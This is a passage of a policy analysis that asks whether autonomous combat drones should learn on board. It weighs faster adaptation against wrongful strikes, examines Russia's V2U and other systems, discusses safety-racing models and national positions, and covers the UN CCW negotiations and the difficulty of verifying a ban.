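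A new jammer loses its value once the other side can counter it. If weapons can adapt within hours, the jammer will work only briefly, so the enemy has more reason to save it for an important attack. Faster adaptation might therefore lead the enemy to change its jamming less often, but at moments when the change does more harm.

The simple average understates the value of on-board learning most in this case. Learning is also hard here, because the weapon has the fewest examples to learn from in the first hours, and an enemy planning an offensive can prepare decoys as well as a jammer. The gain of 25 successes assumes that the weapon still finds a full fix in 2.4 hours, which is more likely against jamming than against netting.

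### Faster answers in a longer campaign

Responding quickly to an enemy can improve a weapon without changing the course of a war. In *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, McCue (1990) reconstructed the contest between Allied aircraft and German submarines leaving their French bases from 1942 to 1944. The aircraft used radar to find surfaced submarines, and the submarines carried receivers to warn them of the radar. After adjusting the aircraft's results for the seasons, McCue estimated that the advantage from an average innovation disappeared within one to two months. The aircraft's effectiveness then oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts. Innovations came roughly every five months, although the statistical evidence for that pattern is marginal.

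Germany was very slow to counter a radar that the Allies introduced early in 1943. The radar had a wavelength of about ten centimetres, which existing German receivers could not detect. The Luftwaffe soon recovered a set from a crashed aircraft, but the submarine command took six months to connect the radar with its losses. A suitable receiver, Naxos, entered service in October.

McCue then used a model of the whole Atlantic campaign to estimate the effect of Naxos arriving in April. In the model, German submarines would have sunk 1,714 merchant ships instead of 1,707. The baseline of 1,707 was 57 ships above the true total, so the seven extra sinkings are best read as "very few". Doubling the number of tanker submarines that refuelled the others at sea would have added about 350 sinkings. Getting more submarines safely home did little to increase the number at sea, because repairs were so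 slow that many were waiting in French ports.

The same could happen with drones. If a unit is short of explosives or pilots, a better recogniser may not help it destroy many more tanks. To establish premise 3, advocates would have to show that out-of-date software was what limited the force.

Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the American effort against the submarines, drew a different lesson in 1945, writing that the side that countered quickly had "a decided advantage". McCue partly agrees. He criticises people who dismiss an innovation because the enemy will eventually answer it, since a series of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one. But in McCue's analysis, the most durable German answer was a change of tactics. Submarines crossed the bay mostly underwater, which made them harder to find but left them less time to hunt ships.

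### Counting wrong strikes

The formula counts a mistaken attack on a bus as just another failed attack. Suppose 5 percent of on-board changes go wrong, and a weapon with a bad change hits civilians or friendly troops in one attack out of ten. If nobody corrects a bad change until the enemy makes its next change, on-board learning produces about three more successes per 100 attacks than a weekly update, but it also causes one wrongful strike per 200 attacks, or one for every six or seven extra successes.

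Using on-board learning only as a stopgap considerably improves the trade-off between extra successes and wrongful strikes. If people replace the learned model every week, additional wrongful strikes fall to about one in 1,700 attacks, with roughly 95 extra successes for each wrongful strike. An army making 10,000 attacks a month would still cause about six additional wrongful strikes in that time.

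## Do cautious states lose to less cautious ones?

No public evidence shows that any state has gained an advantage by letting its weapons learn on their own, or lost by refusing to. Russia's most autonomous known drone, the V2U, appears to run a frozen model that engineers revise between versions. Premise 6, that rivals will use on-board learning anyway, is therefore a forecast. It may still come true, because states have not agreed on a binding rule against such learning and would find one hard to enforce.

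The premise combines four claims:

- rivals field weapons that learn on board;
- those weapons give them a net advantage;
- a state that abstains falls behind;
- no agreement could restrain the rivals.

Each can be true while the others are false. A rival might, for instance, field weapons that learn and lose battles because of them.

### The case against waiting

In a July 2026 CSIS paper on defining autonomy, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." They say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating.

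In the paper, engineers and commanders do the learning. It recommends that American forces experiment with autonomy in their own exercises before the next war. As the forces allow more autonomy, it says, analysts should study each mission, measure performance and assess the risks. A unit could do all of this with frozen models, so the paper does not support weapons that rewrite themselves.

Bondar and Mande are right that waiting has a drawback. A force that never fields a recogniser has no record of how it fails in combat, and so has less data for retraining it. Ukraine has millions of labelled battlefield frames because its drones have been flying for years. But the paper is inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is. It says that Russia has come closest to "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, but that nobody has fielded it yet.

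### Does the V2U learn?

The V2U is an attack drone with a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres and a warhead of up to three kilograms. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* draws on Ukrainian examinations of captured V2Us. Those from June and July 2025 carried mobile network modems, so an operator could probably stay in contact with them, but those from October and November had no communication link. The drone carries a small Nvidia computer running YOLOv5, a widely used image recogniser that Russian developers had trained beforehand.

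CSIS describes no learning in flight, although some of the drone's behaviour looks like it. In May 2025 a group of seven left its planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. When air defences shoot down one drone in a group, the others take evasive action and regroup. A frozen recogniser with fixed flying rules could do all this, just as a chess program can respond to an unfamiliar move without changing its code.

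Engineers made the known changes to the V2U. They removed the modem and built a reconnaissance version with extra batteries and a parachute. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, as saying the Russians had started training the drone to dodge interceptors, which suggests developers were preparing a new version.

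Removing the modem also makes it harder for Russia to learn from every engagement. When an attack drone has no link, engineers can find out what it did only if something else observed it. The reconnaissance version can at least return with images for retraining.

It is uncertain how well the V2U recognises targets. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, armoured vehicles and howitzers are quite easy to detect because they look so different from anything else nearby. However, both armies drive to the front in civilian vehicles too, and the drone could hardly identify these as military unless it saw soldiers in uniform getting in. Learning in flight would not solve this problem unless the drone had correct labels to learn from.

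Other Russian systems follow the same pattern. ZALA appears to have retrained the Lancet's neural networks on larger and better datasets. Another manufacturer, Kronshtadt, offers Mushtra-E, which automates retraining at airbases, headquarters and tactical units in the field. It accepts only trusted data from the customer's own aircraft. Retraining takes place on the ground, so somebody can examine a new version before a drone flies with it, although a hurried unit could let the software load it unchecked. It is unclear whether any Russian unit uses Mushtra-E, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

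Nobody has yet produced a public example to support the claim that rivals field weapons that learn, though Russia, China or another state may have one in secret.

### Is an unreliable weapon an advantage?

Even a ruthless army wants weapons that work, which gives it a reason to test them. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic trigger often fired early or not at all, and its contact trigger tended to fail on a direct hit. The Navy took until late 1943 to correct all three faults. It had skimped on tests to save money and preserve secrecy, not because it was racing a rival, but its submarine crews still had to fight with faulty torpedoes.

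Both armies in Ukraine have been under extreme pressure to find weapons that work, and both have had similar problems with machine learning. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, they struggled to develop and use machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and instead produced more fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a cable. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris.

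The AI that Russia uses in large numbers is also simple, and any advantage Russia has here comes from price and numbers. Once an operator has chosen a target, the Molniya drone can complete its attack even if jamming cuts the link. Its software follows a moving patch of contrast and does not distinguish a tank from a truck. CSIS puts the first version's reported price at about $300, and reports about 2,200 launches of a later version in September 2025, compared with about 400 for the Lancet.

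But a weapon can be unreliable in a way that does its owner little harm. Hitting a bus, unlike missing a tank, may do an army no military harm. Commanders who count only tanks would welcome a drone that learned to find more of them, even if its attacks on civilian vehicles rose by the same number. CSIS notes that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

A less cautious state is therefore most likely to gain where its errors harm other people rather than itself. That gives its opponents a reason to prepare better defences and faster updates, but it does not justify accepting the same errors in their own weapons.

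### Racing to cut tests

Fear of a rival can lead both sides to take risks that neither would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this with teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with probability s. When the level of enmity, e, is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

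If n teams must choose without knowing anyone's capability, each settles on

s = μ/(ne)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, each chooses 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With four teams, three-quarters do. If e falls to 0.5, two teams both take full precautions.

Knowing more about a rival can increase the danger. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies and their capabilities are public. If the stronger team takes more precautions than its lead allows, the weaker team can drop its own precautions and overtake it. The stronger team therefore sets its safety level equal to its lead. When μ is 1, that lead averages one-third, so two-thirds of races end in disaster.

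Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, has warned of a similar effect in military AI. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argues that falling behind is less dangerous than believing there is a race, because that belief leads every government to rush unsafe systems into use. Governments are tempted to cut testing because the harm appears only later. Captain Nunes's argument that Chinese competition justifies dropping the test requirement is an example of the pressure Scharre describes.

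In some respects, this pressure is weaker for weapons than it is in the model. A war over countermeasures has no single finish line, and a side that is behind in March may be ahead in May. In the model, skimping on safety always improves a team's chance of winning, but an army that fields a badly tested recogniser may destroy fewer tanks. The model fits better when errors harm civilians, because the side that cuts its tests then benefits without suffering the harm itself.

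### The price of restraint

The simple formula for update delay, with the same invented success rates, gives a rough estimate of how much restraint would disadvantage a force. Suppose a rival's on-board learning always finds a full fix within 2.4 hours, and each side faces a new countermeasure every 60 days. A cautious force with weekly supervised updates could then match the rival's successes by launching about 9 percent more drones.

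If countermeasures change every five days, a force with daily updates needs about 15 percent more drones, but one with weekly updates needs almost three and a half times as many. If half of the important attacks come on the first day after each change, even a force with daily updates needs about 50 percent more. A state that refuses on-board learning therefore needs modestly more drones in most of these cases if its supervised updates are fast, but may need far more if they are slow.

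A country under invasion might refuse to wait even a short time for a better test if it could lose a city in the meantime. States have abandoned other restraints under such a threat. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. A government that thought on-board learning would hold the front would probably abandon a ban on it too.

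Ukraine's experience supports this argument less than one might expect. Ukraine has been fighting to survive for nearly five years and has plenty of skilled programmers, yet the documented fixes came from people who wrote firmware, retrained models or changed equipment. A defender also fights among its own people, so if a Ukrainian drone over occupied territory learns to mistake buses for troop carriers, the passengers it kills will often be Ukrainian.

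Still, its leaders could reasonably decide that occupation would be worse. That would justify an emergency permission more easily than a general one, because countries at peace have time to buy access to their weapons' software and train teams to retrain it. A government could test a learning procedure in peacetime, keep it switched off, and decide in advance what would justify turning it on.

### What governments say about learning weapons

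China has put the subject before the UN weapons talks explicitly. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five characteristics:

- they carry enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes at any stage of the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
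- they evolve, learning from their surroundings and expanding their abilities beyond human expectations.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* stresses that the ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics. The imaginary drone could retrain its recogniser every ten minutes and remain lawful under this proposal as long as somebody could call it back. It might not count as evolving either, since a drone that learns to recognise netted tanks is doing what its designers expected. Few armies would want a weapon that met the whole definition, so China would give up very little by banning it.

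Chinese delegates disagree that the definition is narrow. According to interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they think weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

France has come closer to a rule about learning itself. In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee advised the country to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. The committee defined these partly by their ability to change their own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. That advice would rule out a drone that added pickup trucks to its own target list, but it might permit one that learned within limits its commanders had set.

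British policy since 2022 has opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This standard concerns what people do in an attack. A model that changes between attacks could meet it or fail it, depending on how well the people in charge still understand the weapon.

The United States accepts that military AI may learn continuously, but has called for that learning to be supervised. Under its non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Britain and France endorsed, states should test military AI throughout its life. If a system learns or updates continuously, they should also check, for example through monitoring, that its critical safety features have not deteriorated.

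The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with stricter rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that weapons must identify, select and attack targets in a predictable and reliable way, and that states must test them in realistic and varied conditions. It would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The paper does not mention weapons that learn, but a weapon whose recogniser has changed since its last test would have great difficulty meeting these requirements.

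In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the Chinese account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

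Neither statement addresses learning. China's 2022 paper applies the phrase "always under human control" to weapons China considers acceptable, including highly autonomous ones that people can suspend at any time. China could therefore field a drone that retrains itself without breaking its commitment as it has defined it.

### The UN negotiations

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, said states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

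Much depends on what counts as a mission parameter. Elsewhere the draft mentions limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. A drone could learn to recognise tanks under netting without formally changing any of these limits, even if it also began to mistake tractors for tanks. Another provision, which fits this case better, calls for legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. But a government might argue that it had already reviewed the learning procedure as part of the original weapon.

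The draft also applied only to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator, so it would not cover a piloted drone with a recogniser that learns.

States weakened a later version in September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Xinhua's summary of the same report, 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that they removed the requirement for weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Each country brought about ten lawyers to the closed final session, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes. Predictability would have been the hardest condition for weapons with on-board learning to meet.

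The provision on mission parameters may have remained in the adopted report. Hours before the group adopted it, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. This suggests that the paragraph still limited changes to those parameters, but it doesn't show whether the paragraph still mentioned machine learning.

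The CCW works by consensus, so a single great power can block a decision (Creutz, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, 2026). By early September, more than 70 states supported using the experts' text as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). At the review conference in November, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

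Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in that proposal. On the last night, states settled for a weaker mandate to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is undecided. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), they will keep drafting until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding.

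Support for voluntary commitments has fallen too. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the declaration of a 2024 summit on military AI, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor. A binding agreement among the main military powers is therefore unlikely before 2028. This does not prove that no agreement could ever restrain them, since the many states that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

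### Could anyone check?

Even a willing group of states would find a ban on on-board learning hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their size, but two drones may have the same airframe, camera, processor and trained recogniser and differ only in a software setting, like the optional human approval in the US Navy researchers' design.

Watching the drones would reveal little about whether they learn in flight. If they recognise a new kind of netting the day after it appears, they may have learned it in flight, received an update overnight, or already had it in a stored library.

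Wreckage could provide better evidence. If several drones from one batch contained slightly different parameters, investigators would suspect that the models had changed after launch, although a staged release of updates could also explain the differences. Training software in a drone's memory would be stronger evidence. But engineers can encrypt or erase that memory, and a crash may destroy it.

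States could lodge a digital fingerprint of each approved model with an inspector. This short code, computed from the model's file, changes if anyone alters a single parameter but does not reveal the parameters. Inspectors could use it to check whether the model in a recovered drone was the approved one, but would learn nothing about drones they never recovered. Examining the learning software itself would require much more access, which states are unlikely to grant. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the UN report should require states to share source code or training data.

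A ban can last without inspections if breaking it brings little benefit. China's 2022 paper cites the 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no inspection system, yet no state is known to have used such lasers on a large scale, probably in part because armies have other ways to disable soldiers. On-board learning might tempt armies more, especially one expecting a decisive first day or facing new jamming every week. The temptation would shrink as supervised updates got faster, because a state that secretly broke the ban would then gain only a few hours or days on those that kept it.
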